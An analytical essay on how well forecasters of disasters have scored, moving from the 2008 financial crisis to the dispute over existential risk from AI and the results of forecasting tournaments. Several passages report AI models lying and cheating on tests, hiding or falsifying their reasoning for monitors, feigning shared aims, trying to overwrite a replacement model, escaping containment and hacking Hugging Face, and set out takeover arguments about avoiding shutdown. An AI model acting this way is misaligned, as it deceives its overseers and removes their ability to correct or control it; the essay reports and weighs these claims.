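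Shiller was more careful than the others. In 2006 he warned of a "significant risk" of a very bad period, with foreclosures, trouble in financial markets and possibly a recession. He had been right about shares too. *Irrational Exuberance* appeared in March 2000, the month the dot-com boom peaked. But he had already told the Federal Reserve in December 1996 that share prices were too high, and prices doubled before they fell. In the 2010s his best-known measure, which compares share prices with ten years of company profits, made American shares look expensive almost continuously while they nearly tripled in price. Shiller generally used it to predict poor returns over about a decade, not a crash the next year. His record is good on whether prices were out of line but poor on when that would matter, which he mostly didn't claim to know.

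### False alarms and missed disasters

A defender of the warners can reply that average accuracy is the wrong way to score them. In the imaginary example, the cautious forecaster is right 90% of the time but never useful. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who tracked about 80,000 predictions by political experts, similarly told Freakonomics that someone who predicted every year that Hosni Mubarak would remain president of Egypt would have done extremely well until 2011, when a revolution removed him.

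Suppose a country can protect itself from a recession in any given year for 1 unit. If it acts on the jumpy forecaster's warnings, it pays for 26 precautions and avoids 8 recessions, which is worthwhile if a recession costs more than 26/8, or 3.25 units. If a recession costs 20 units, the jumpy forecaster saves the country 134 units over the century, while the cautious one saves it nothing, although he is right more often.

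The reply also has limits. Taking the precaution every year would cost 74 units more than following the jumpy forecaster and avoid 2 more recessions. If a recession costs more than 37 units, taking the precaution every year is the better policy, and the country doesn't need a forecaster. Rules that require banks to hold plenty of capital at all times are an example of this policy. Warnings are most useful when a disaster costs enough to justify some false alarms but not enough to justify permanent precautions.

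These thresholds also depend on how often the disaster happens. If it comes once in 1,000 years and the sign is as reliable as before, there are about 250 false alarms for each disaster caught, so the precaution is worthwhile only if the loss would be at least about 250 times its cost. The essayist Nassim Taleb argues that people should prepare for rare disasters without trying to forecast them. Denrell thinks Taleb's philosophy seems coherent but suspects that a few successes may have won over his admirers. Taleb is right that a missed disaster can matter more than any number of small errors. But deciding that a precaution is worth its cost requires a rough judgment, even if unstated, of how likely the disaster is.

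Much of the conflict disappears if forecasters give probabilities. A cautious forecaster who only says "no" leaves out the most useful thing he knows, which is that the chance of a recession has risen from 10% to 31%. An official who hears "31%" can compare it with her own costs. Giving the probability also scores better. A common method squares the gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 for a recession and 0 for none, and adds up the results, so lower is better. Over the 26 years in which the sign appears, always answering "yes" scores 18, always answering "no" scores 8, and always answering "31%" scores 5.5.

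Lerch and colleagues suggest that people who care mainly about disasters use probability scoring rules that give extra weight to extreme outcomes but still count every forecast, including those made in quiet years. A forecaster who always exaggerates the danger loses points each time nothing happens, so he can't win just by predicting the disaster that eventually comes.

Roubini moved toward this kind of forecast. Adam (2011) reported in *Roubini Says ‘Perfect Storm’ May Threaten Global Economy* that he gave a one-in-three chance that American debt, a Chinese slowdown and other troubles would combine to stunt world growth from 2013. World growth that year was modest, with no new slump. That doesn't make him wrong, because he had thought it twice as likely that the storm would not come. Judging how good his probabilities were would take many forecasts of this kind, and someone who forecasts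 only banking crises will rarely make enough. At the Basel Committee's rate of one every 20 to 25 years, a 40-year career in one country covers about two crises and 38 years in which a warning would be a false alarm.

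## The AI risk dispute and who the dissenters are

Nobody can yet list the people who were right about AI risk, as Dirk Bezemer did for the 2008 financial crisis, because the event that would settle the argument has not occurred. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy for a 99% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on neural networks, thinks the chance is effectively zero. Which of them is the dissenter depends on whether we count researchers, the staff of AI companies, governments or the public, and on the year.

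### How the early warnings fared

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, has argued for about 25 years that a machine much more intelligent than people might kill everyone while pursuing some strange goal of its own. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 blog post about Yudkowsky's book of that name, Aaronson says that around 2008 he "followed the lead" of most of his computer science colleagues, who thought the worry comically premature when AI was so primitive and the world had so many other problems.

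That was partly an answer on the merits, since AI in 2008 was primitive. But Aaronson admits he took his view from his colleagues, some of whom had presumably taken theirs from each other, as in an information cascade. He also used to ask Yudkowsky's circle what they expected him to do about the risk, and he still thinks that was a fair question. Central bankers discounted Borio and White's warning about credit booms because they disliked the remedy, whereas Yudkowsky's warning hardly came with a remedy that a computer scientist could act on. Aaronson even sees a case that the warnings backfired, because they drew the attention of people such as Elon Musk and Google's founders to powerful AI and so helped bring about DeepMind and OpenAI.

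Opinion moved quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023, many leading researchers signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. That May, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with LeCun, signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Aaronson changed his mind partly because of what the new systems could do and partly because they had begun to lie to people in pursuit of a goal and cheat on tests, as Yudkowsky had predicted. This is real evidence for Yudkowsky, but only for the early part of his argument. An AI that cheats on a test is far from being able to defeat humanity, just as overpriced houses in 2005 were far from a run on the banks.

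Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and takes the risks seriously, complained in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024. He thought the backlash that followed was inevitable because they sounded religious and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them.

### Counting the worried

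A journalist could truthfully report from Field's survey of 111 AI experts either that most are worried or that they are about evenly split, depending on the question cited. In the survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. Since these figures add up to 120%, at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements. In addition, 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is too far away to be worth worrying about. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

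Field also cites a much larger survey by the research group AI Impacts, which questioned thousands of researchers who had published conference papers. Roughly 40% of them gave catastrophic outcomes a chance of more than 10%, a minority too large to call a fringe. Both surveys are getting old, and Field warned that results from a few years ago may no longer hold. People who then thought AGI too remote to matter have since seen an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for more than 150 years.

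Staff at the AI companies expect faster progress than most people do. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, report a survey that Anthropic ran in August and published in October. According to a summary on the Korean forum PyTorchKR (2026), 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees answered mostly the same questions.

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
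| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Think that by 2030 AI could handle 80% or more of the job they do now | 5% of workers | over half |
| Average share of their own working time they think AI could cover by 2030 | 28% among workers | 75% |
| Say that tasks AI is suited to take a quarter of the time or less with it | 26% of those who use it at work | 59% |

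These questions are about ability and jobs, so they don't measure how many employees fear a catastrophe. But the answers do show that the staff are far more likely than the public to accept one premise of the warnings, that very capable AI is coming soon. Their agreement is weaker evidence than 1,334 independent opinions would be, because people who expect AI to change everything are more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic. But the staff work with the newest models every day, which is a good reason to take their estimates seriously.

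*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be released safely. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, and others want the companies to stop training new models. The sources said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them.

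"Many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 employees, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than others do. So the report is poor evidence of how common the fear is, but better evidence that it exists among people who have seen models that outsiders have not. Some have also said so under their own names. Anthropic's head of alignment, whose team tries to make models do what people intend, wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast "for us to keep safe".

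The public is worried too, but mostly about other things. In Anthropic's (2026) survey of nearly 52,000 Americans at the end of 2025, the most common fears were that people would lose their jobs to AI (64%) and that they would come to depend on it for their thinking (56%). *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), a poll from May, found that 69% of American adults expect AI to weaken the bonds between people and 64% expect it to undermine their sense of purpose. According to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026), the pollster Pew found that most Americans are now more concerned than excited about AI's place in everyday life, compared with 37% in 2021.

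These people shouldn't be counted on Yudkowsky's side, since a person who fears for her job may think talk of extinction absurd. But the two groups' concerns overlap somewhat. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told Robert Wiblin in a 2025 interview that the public's anxiety includes a fear that AI is fundamentally uncontrollable, while AI experts are profoundly optimistic. That optimism is consistent with the 40% who gave catastrophe more than a 10% chance, because someone can expect a good outcome and still think a terrible one is far too likely.

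Governments have changed position on AI risk as their leaders changed. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, compares what two American vice presidents said at international summits on AI. In Britain in 2023, Kamala Harris promised to address every kind of AI risk, including "threats to humanity as a whole". In Paris in 2025, J.D. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. A researcher who held the same moderate view throughout would have agreed with the American government in 2023 and dissented from it in 2025. The European Union adopted mandatory rules, while the United States relied on voluntary ones.

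Bommasani's main complaint is that no established body forms a scientific consensus on AI policy. The nearest thing is the International Scientific Report on AI, which Bengio led, with 96 experts and an advisory panel that 30 countries helped nominate. Its job is to gather evidence, not to settle disagreements about it. Bommasani wants NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, to build that consensus, and points to the United Nations' climate panel, whose authors debate in repeated meetings and record any remaining disagreements.

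A warning is a minority view only relative to a prevailing one. When Susan Bies warned the Federal Reserve's policy committee in 2005, the committee's view was on the record. The majority view on AI risk varies by group, so people who warn about AI and people who think the warnings are nonsense can each be in the minority in one group and the majority in another. Among researchers, Yampolskiy's 99% risk estimate is almost certainly a minority view, and LeCun's near-zero estimate may well be one too.

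### Four positions

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who heads the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, put the most alarming case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument begins with how companies train AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a modern system's behavior scores well. They don't write its goals into it, so nobody knows exactly what goals it has acquired. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sweetness because sugar was a good source of energy. People then invented sweeteners with no energy in them. Likewise, a preference that makes an AI behave well throughout training might lead it to behave very differently once it has more options.

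The next step is instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference. An AI whose goals differ from ours would therefore have reason to avoid being switched off and to take over the energy and materials that people use. If it were far more capable than we are, it would succeed. Engineers could not learn from this failure as they usually do, because nobody would be left. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments should agree to stop the development of such systems everywhere.

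Many researchers, including Aaronson, accept parts of this argument and think the risk is serious but uncertain. Aaronson doubts that an AI's goals are as independent of its intelligence as the argument requires. He also suspects that practical obstacles would get in the way of the scenario in which the AI covers the planet with self-replicating machines in hours or days. Still, he thinks that someone who accepts only a quarter of the book should want governments to be more cautious.

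People can follow the same argument about AI risk and reach very different estimates of the danger. Suppose the argument has four steps: companies build AI far beyond human ability, its goals differ from ours, it acts on them against us, and we fail to stop it. Someone who gives each step a 98% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, arrives at a 92% chance of disaster. At 50% per step the result is about 6%, and at 10% it is one in 10,000. Someone who gives each step even odds isn't convinced of any of them, but 6% is still a much higher risk than engineers would accept for a bridge. These figures may be too low because they leave out other routes to disaster.

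Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the view of AI that this sum depends on. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI with electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that people will stay in control of AI and that its effects will arrive over decades, not that it is unimportant. They distinguish between inventing a new method, building useful products, and organisations learning to use them, which is slow. Factories took about forty years to get much out of electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. They expect hospitals and power stations to be slower still, because mistakes there can do serious harm and regulators are watching.

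On this view, a company would not give an important job to an AI that had already misbehaved in minor ones, so people would usually discover a system's flaws before giving it much power. Narayanan and Kapoor also think nobody has a sound basis for estimating the risk of extinction, because there are no past cases to count and no tested theory to calculate from. They prefer policies that would help society withstand many kinds of accident and misuse, and they worry that restricting AI to a few companies would make society more fragile.

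Recent breakthroughs do not refute this, because Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is mainly about how fast people adopt AI, and AI can produce a mathematical proof long before a hospital changes its procedures. Their argument is weakest for the AI companies, because a laboratory that uses its own unreleased model to help build the next one doesn't have to wait for anyone else to adopt it. According to Mills, staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, which would put the most powerful systems where the usual obstacles to adoption are weakest.

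LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, expects AI to become very capable but not to escape control. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs his argument from a podcast interview. He argues that if someone sends an AI to manipulate you, your own AI assistant will be at least as clever and will block it, as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also argues that every past technology has brought countermeasures, and that nobody will keep a decisive lead because breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry. He therefore expects people to develop AI gradually and fix problems as they appear.

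The spam filter comparison holds only if your assistant is on your side, and Yudkowsky worries about whether we can build an AI that reliably is. The claim that breakthroughs spread is easier to check. Mills's sources say that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than any they have released, which counts against the claim, although rivals may yet catch up. LeCun's best point is that engineers have usually made dangerous machines safe by building them, watching them fail and improving them. Yampolskiy replies that an existential risk allows no second chance.

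### Where the arguments divide

Koçak and colleagues studied whether optimists and pessimists about existential risk from AI disagree about facts, the future or values, in a paper published in December 2025 and revised in September 2026. They used several language models to break down the arguments in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many prominent people in AI. The models sorted the premises of each argument into five kinds: definitions, facts about the present, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, and values. The models then compared every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker.

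In 82% of the resulting 9,182 pairs, the two conclusions directly contradicted each other. The figure was 37% for pairs about jobs and 26% for pairs about AI and human relationships. On existential risk, the two sides disagreed mostly about forecasts and about cause and effect. LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today, but they disagree about how fast its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure.

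The conclusion that values matter little here depends partly on what the models inferred. Speakers left at least one premise unspoken in three-quarters of the arguments, most often a value, and the models had to supply what was missing. Two human coders checked the results for a sample of 30 speakers. The guests were also chosen by one podcaster. But the result is plausible, because hardly anyone defends human extinction, and it agrees with Anthropic's survey. In that survey, staff and the public drew much the same connection between AI doing their work and higher unemployment, and differed mainly about how capable AI would become.

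A disagreement about forecasts is in principle easier to settle than one about values. Researchers can already score some forecasts of AI progress because the predicted dates have passed. The causal claims are harder to test because they concern a kind of machine that doesn't exist yet.

### Price's rule

The two sides also disagree about who has to prove what. In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI was already doing harm. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) replied that this broke a basic rule of safety. Huw Price, a philosopher, is not a neutral party, since he is a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. His rule is that the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. Hospitals follow this rule when they keep patients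 with chest pains for tests, even though they know most of them are not having a heart attack.

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber seals in its booster rockets. Engineers at the company that supplied the boosters had argued for hours that the launch was too dangerous. NASA officials said they were appalled by the warning, and the company's managers overruled their engineers. NASA's management claimed to aim for one disaster in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100.

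Price argues that if AI could kill eight billion people, we should demand far better odds than for *Challenger*, where seven died. As a crude upper limit on acceptable risk, he suggests the rate for commercial flying, about one serious accident in ten million flights. Anyone who says we can set the danger aside must therefore be almost certain, while anyone who says it deserves attention needs only to show that it isn't wildly improbable. Price thinks this asymmetry is fair, for the same reason that a criminal court requires more of the prosecution than of the defence. He doesn't claim to know how large the risk is, but he says *Nature* could not have had the expertise to dismiss it.

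This seems right as a criticism of the editorial. A sceptic who puts the chance of extinction at half a percent may think he has rejected the warnings, but his estimate is 50,000 times Price's limit.

The rule is less helpful for deciding what to do next. One chance in ten million of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 800 lives, leaving out future generations. That would justify paying many researchers to study the problem, but not halting a technology that might cure diseases and save far more than 800 people. At a chance of 1%, the expected loss is 80 million lives, and the case for drastic action looks much stronger. So the size of the risk still matters a great deal after we agree to take it seriously, and the rule doesn't address it.

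It also needs a way to screen out cranks, since anyone can announce that a new invention will end the world. Price proposes listening to experts, so far as we can tell who they are, and notes that leading AI scientists are among those worried. He concedes that major figures are on both sides, and that the link between the experts and the danger was less direct than in the shuttle case because AGI was not about to launch. He made the second concession in 2023, and it would be harder to make now.

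The editorial's other argument was that talk of extinction takes attention away from present harms. Price replies that we can care about both, and that rules made for today's AI will shape what is possible later. He admits that money and time are limited, so the argument has some force when a regulator has only one team to work on both problems, but it is no reason to think the risk of extinction isn't real.

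### Each side's charge against the other

*Nature* also suggested that fear of an all-powerful AI suits technology companies, because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The companies themselves have given this charge some support. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market, so the warning apparently didn't deter many buyers. But the warning is weak evidence that Anthropic was using fear to attract investment, because companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly so that investors can't later sue them for failing to disclose one.

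The charge fits the companies' executives better than most of the people who warn. Yudkowsky was making his argument long before an AI industry existed to profit from it. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned over safety in September, and on the day the shares began trading he spoke to more than a hundred protesters outside the company's headquarters. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Employees at both companies told Mills that they feared their bosses would put profit before safety. The warnings from these people go against the companies' interests and sometimes against their own.

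Anthropic replies that it wants to show that a careful company can succeed, so that others have to compete on safety. An insincere executive would say the same, so the statement is little evidence either way of whether he is sincere. His actions are better evidence if he has to give something up to take them. Anthropic's spokesperson pointed to a delay in training a recent model so that the company could improve its security, which a purely cynical company would avoid. Many people have stopped listening to the executives. In a survey that the News International reported in August, about three in four Americans aged 18 to 34 did not trust Amodei to act responsibly with AI.

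Interests can distort reassurance too. LeCun gave many of his reassuring interviews while working for Meta, which stood to gain from light regulation. His job is no better a reason to ignore his argument about countermeasures than Amodei's shares are to ignore Amodei's essay.

The warners' main complaint is that sceptics haven't engaged with the arguments. Field tested something close to this by asking the 111 experts how well they knew four ideas from AI safety research. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Experts who knew the safety terms worried more. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

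Field concluded that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it, but the survey supports this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Part of that correlation may come from the roughly ten respondents who were safety researchers, since they naturally know the terms and worry about the risk. Most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and about one in ten answered. Those already interested in safety were probably more likely to reply.

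The direction of the link is also uncertain, because people who worry about something read about it. People who can define the terms of homeopathy presumably believe in it more than others do, but that isn't evidence that it works. Experts can also know an idea without knowing its name. About half of Field's respondents agreed that advanced AI will develop drives toward self-preservation and control, which is roughly the idea called instrumental convergence.

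Field also had each participant read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. A short text can teach only so much, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so the study could have missed a small effect. Still, if ignorance of the arguments were the main obstacle, we might expect a clear statement of them to have changed opinions a little more.

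The charge is fair against people who dismiss the subject in a sentence, but not against Narayanan and Kapoor or LeCun, who have given detailed reasons. Koçak and colleagues found that optimistic conclusions on the podcast rested on an average of 5.47 premises and pessimistic ones on 5.85, a difference too small to suggest that only one side argues for its view. In Field's survey, the most concerned experts knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could make the same complaint about them.

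Both sides have labels that let them avoid answering the other's arguments. Critics quoted in the *Washington Post* in 2023 said the warnings sounded "closer to a religion than research", and Amodei makes much the same comparison about people more worried than he is. "Doomer" and "accelerationist" also describe a kind of person without addressing the argument.

### Crying wolf

The most common objection to the warnings is that people have heard them before. OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 model for months in 2019 because it feared misuse, and GPT-2 now looks harmless. Companies have since released stronger models, some of which caused alarm, without catastrophe.

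In the Astral Codex Ten post *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Scott Alexander argues that a warning about possible danger isn't discredited when earlier risks turn out to be harmless. He imagines a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. His doctor tells him not to take 100 mg because nobody knows whether it is safe, but he takes it and is fine. She warns him again about 250 mg and 500 mg, and he is fine both times. He decides she is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor was never wrong, because she had said only that each dose might be dangerous.

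How much a harmless release should count against someone who warned of disaster depends on how likely they said disaster was. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that each new model carries a 2% chance of disaster and that it carries none. After three harmless releases, the probability of the 2% view falls only from 50% to 48.5%, and it would take about 34 to halve the odds. If the warning had instead been of a 50% chance each time, one harmless release would halve the odds, and three would lower the probability of that view to 11%. People who accuse the whole field of crying wolf often treat warnings of a small chance as if they were warnings of a large one. The GPT-2 case also doesn't fit the accusation well, since OpenAI was worried about things like fake news, not extinction.

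The same arithmetic limits what the warner can claim. If he would have said "this one might be dangerous" about every model, his warning is no more evidence of danger than a yearly prediction of a banking crisis is evidence that one is coming. Any reason to worry has to come from his argument or from the model itself.

Alexander accepts that his reply doesn't cover every repeated alarm. He imagines a woman who says before each election that the Republicans will abolish democracy if they win. Nothing makes that more likely with each election, so she should lose credibility each time it fails to happen. But a drug becomes more dangerous as the dose rises, and he thinks AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. He argues that it would be surprising if AI still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists in the year 2500.

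Few sceptics would deny that. But it is a much smaller claim than Yudkowsky's, and the doctor's example assumes there is a fatal dose. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that society builds up tolerance as AI becomes more capable. Alexander's reply shows that a run of harmless models doesn't refute the warnings, but it leaves open whether AI would cause extinction at any level of capability.

Yudkowsky and Soares give harmless models even less weight as evidence of safety. They argue in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book, that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. An AI clever enough to win would not attack before it was ready, they say, and people would blame a smaller disaster on terrorists or on the AI's stupidity. If so, the period before a catastrophe would look just as calm as it would if no catastrophe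 were coming. For the same reason, Donald Kohn's audience in 2005 could learn little about hidden tail risk from the calm markets he described.

This protects the theory from the crying-wolf objection, but it also means that the calm it predicts can't count as evidence for it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need other evidence, and they point to tests in which models cheated on programming tasks, pretended to share their developers' aims or tried to overwrite the model meant to replace them. They complain that the world responded with indifference. Sceptics answered that this behaviour was rare, that it occurred in contrived laboratory settings, and that the models may have been playing a role. That answer was reasonable in August 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares were writing, but it is harder to defend now that, as Mills reports, unreleased models have been responsible for incidents outside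 the laboratory, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models.

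## How forecasters of AI progress and AI risk have scored

Nobody can yet check a forecast that AI will or won't end humanity, but we can now check some forecasts of AI progress. The best collection comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A summary that Bridget Williams wrote with the institute lists 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Superforecasters are generalists with unusually accurate records on short-range questions, such as who will win a foreign election or what gold will cost. The experts worked on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or other dangers.

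### The 2022 tournament

Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. In the third stage, the institute merged superforecaster teams with expert teams. In the fourth, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own.

Paying forecasters for accuracy about extinction doesn't work, because nobody would be alive to receive the money if it happened. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the tournament's organisers instead paid mostly for persuasive arguments, for accuracy about intermediate events such as a small pandemic, and for correctly guessing other participants' answers. They defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving, and catastrophe as at least a tenth of the world's population dying within five years.

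Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed the results in a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

| Chance by 2100 | Experts on the subject | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2% |
| Nuclear war causes extinction | 0.5% | 0.07% |
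| A natural event, such as an asteroid, causes extinction | 0.004% | about the same |

Karger concluded from the last row that experts don't simply exaggerate every small probability, since the two groups agreed where both had a long record of past events to work from. But people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases, so part of the gap may come from different general views of how fragile the world is.

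The experts were also an unusual sample. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which prioritizes existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, noticed nobody in his part of the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning. The 3% is therefore a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believed.

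The format of the question may also have affected the estimates. In a separate survey of the public by the organisers, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. A member of the institute's staff expected a much smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who were used to probabilities or had already thought about the subject. That is plausible, but an effect much smaller than a million-fold could still be large. Because the two groups answered the same question, the gap between them is more trustworthy than either group's number.

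### Why so few people changed their minds

The organisers had hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would bring the two groups' views closer together. In four months of discussion, neither group persuaded the other much. The institute asked a few participants again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and they had mostly not changed their minds.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when the result is unlikely to embarrass them. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The first observation is ambiguous because Yudkowsky's theory also implies a few ordinary years followed by disaster,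 so someone who sincerely believed it would make the same forecasts. The second is harder to explain without confirmation bias, although people who spend their time among the worried may have a skewed idea of what others think.

McCluskey blamed the format. The discussion covered 59 questions, and the organisers encouraged everyone to spread their attention widely, so there was little time for the few questions that mattered most. Many superforecasters thought the recent advances were hype, like earlier ones, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Other participants complained of comment threads with a dozen near-strangers, where a reply could take a week.

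### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller follow-up project that dealt only with AI. It recruited eleven sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) and eleven experts who were worried about AI. It found the worried group through effective altruists and the staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Because the institute hand-picked both groups, their sizes don't show how common either view is.

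Over eight weeks, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median member of the worried group put in 31. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the arguments weren't what had changed their estimates.

Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so lack of understanding was not the main problem. Karger doubts that 1,000 hours would have brought agreement, but this remains a guess, because the worried participants put in far less time than the sceptics and nobody ran a longer version.

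The participants also searched for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude that the leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance. Karger said their estimate of the chance of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1% if it happened.

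The sceptics did not expect the bad news that would raise their estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. A person's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by likelihood, so if the bad news has a 1% chance of arriving, its absence can lower the estimate only to about 0.09%. The sceptics therefore expected their estimate in 2030 to be almost the same as it was already. Averaged over both possible answers, resolving a top crux would close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. The institute suspects that this is normal for deep disagreements, because people would disagree less to begin with if one question could settle the matter.

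The two groups agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Very bad outcomes included a collapse in population or human well-being as well as existential catastrophe. The groups disagreed widely on when AI would replace people as the main force shaping the future, with a median answer of 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics.

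Rodriguez took this to mean that both groups should favor many of the same precautions. That only partly follows, because a government that expects the danger in 2450 can reasonably leave most of the work to later generations, who will know more about it. The finding does mean that the sceptics were mostly not claiming that AI is safe, and that their low estimates for this century depend heavily on events unfolding slowly.

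The institute found that the two groups behind these forecasts had different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried began from what happened to other large animals when a more intelligent species arrived, and they put more trust in arguments with many steps. Commenters disagreed about whether that trust was justified. One argued that people who predict a break with the past have to use theory, since past experience doesn't support their prediction. Another accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument which fails to persuade people with good forecasting records probably has a flaw. The reply has some force, but it assumes that skill at short-range forecasting makes people good judges of such arguments, and the tournament lets us check that assumption.

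### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and these covered subjects including AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons and clean energy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found almost no difference in overall accuracy between superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public.

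On AI, both groups had underestimated progress. The institute looked up how much probability each had given to the result that occurred.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
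| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts, but this is valid only if the questions were independent. The rapid improvement of language models contributed to all four results, so the evidence is probably not much stronger than a single ratio of 3 or 4. The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters, but the Olympiad result still surprised them badly.

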